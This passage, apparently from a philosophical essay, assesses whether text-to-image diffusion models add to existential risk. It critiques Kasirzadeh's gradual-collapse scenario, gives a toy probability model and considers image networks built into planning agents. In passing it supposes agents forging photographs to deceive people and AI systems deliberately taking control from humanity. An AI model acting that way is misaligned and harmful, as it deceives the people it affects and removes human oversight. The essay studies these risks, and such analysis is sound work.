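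In this scenario, image generators produce convincing fake pictures that help to destroy the trust people would need to recover, but most of the other disruptions would remain without them. The cyberattack comes from AI-powered networks that Kasirzadeh describes as having "agentic abilities", and AI agents manage much of the economy. The scenario is therefore better evidence that AI as a whole could contribute to a gradual collapse than that image generators could cause one.

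Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its long-term potential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Permanent damage distinguishes an existential catastrophe from an ordinary one, and it is the least supported part of the scenario.

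Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh responds that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring the separate parts of society for signs that they are approaching a breaking point. But the paper doesn't work out where those breaking points are, and leaves simulations to later work. For now, the accumulative hypothesis describes a possible route but gives little idea of how likely it is.

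Some invented numbers show how small an image generator's contribution could be without reaching zero. Let $s$ be the probability of a severe global shock this century, and let $q$ be the probability that society fails to recover from it. If fake pictures raise $q$ from $q_0$ to $q_1$ and change nothing else, then

$$\Delta = s\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

If the chance of a shock is 20% and $q$ rises from 1% to 1.1%, $\Delta$ is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Nobody knows the real values, and the rise in $q$ could be far smaller. But the argument from non-agency works only if the rise is exactly zero, and the model's lack of goals is no reason to expect that.

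### Image generators as parts of agents

An image generator can also contribute to a danger by becoming part of an agent. Developers have already built diffusion networks into planners and robot controllers, so a network that has no goals today may later become part of a system that does. A better network can help that system pursue its goals more effectively.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* makes a similar point about language models that can plan but do not act. It argues that they are not an existential threat in themselves but will make future agents more capable. It suggests that developers might do better to build agents sooner, before a lot of planning ability accumulates for them to use. That would be risky, because it would also leave less time to learn how to control agents. Still, the underlying worry is reasonable, since an agent can gain all at once a capability that took years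 to develop.

How much an image generator would add depends on which abilities the agent lacks. An agent trying to deceive people could use one to forge photographs or documents, but it could also do this through a commercial service, without containing an image model. A video model that predicts the results of actions would be more useful for choosing what to do, and a language model would contribute more to persuasion and long-term planning. A model that only turns captions into still pictures seems to be one of the less important components, though it could share much of its design with the more important ones.

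When an image generator becomes part of an agent, people have to judge the safety of the whole system. The image network may be unchanged, and it may still pursue no goal when run alone. But the combined system has observations, actions and a goal, so the network's own lack of agency is no longer a reason to think the system is safe.

### The conclusion that survives

The argument is much more secure if it is limited to catastrophes in which an AI system deliberately takes control from people. A system must pursue a goal to do that, and a frozen image generator does not. The limited argument does not cover misuse or gradual damage, nor does it apply to a planner or robot controller built from the same network.

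Today's image generators probably also add little to existential risk by the other routes, but this is mainly because they make pictures and reason poorly. A protein-design model or a very capable question-answering system could also lack goals without having those limits. The narrowest conclusion the argument from non-agency supports is that a frozen text-to-image diffusion model, used only to return pictures, will not itself try to take control from humanity.
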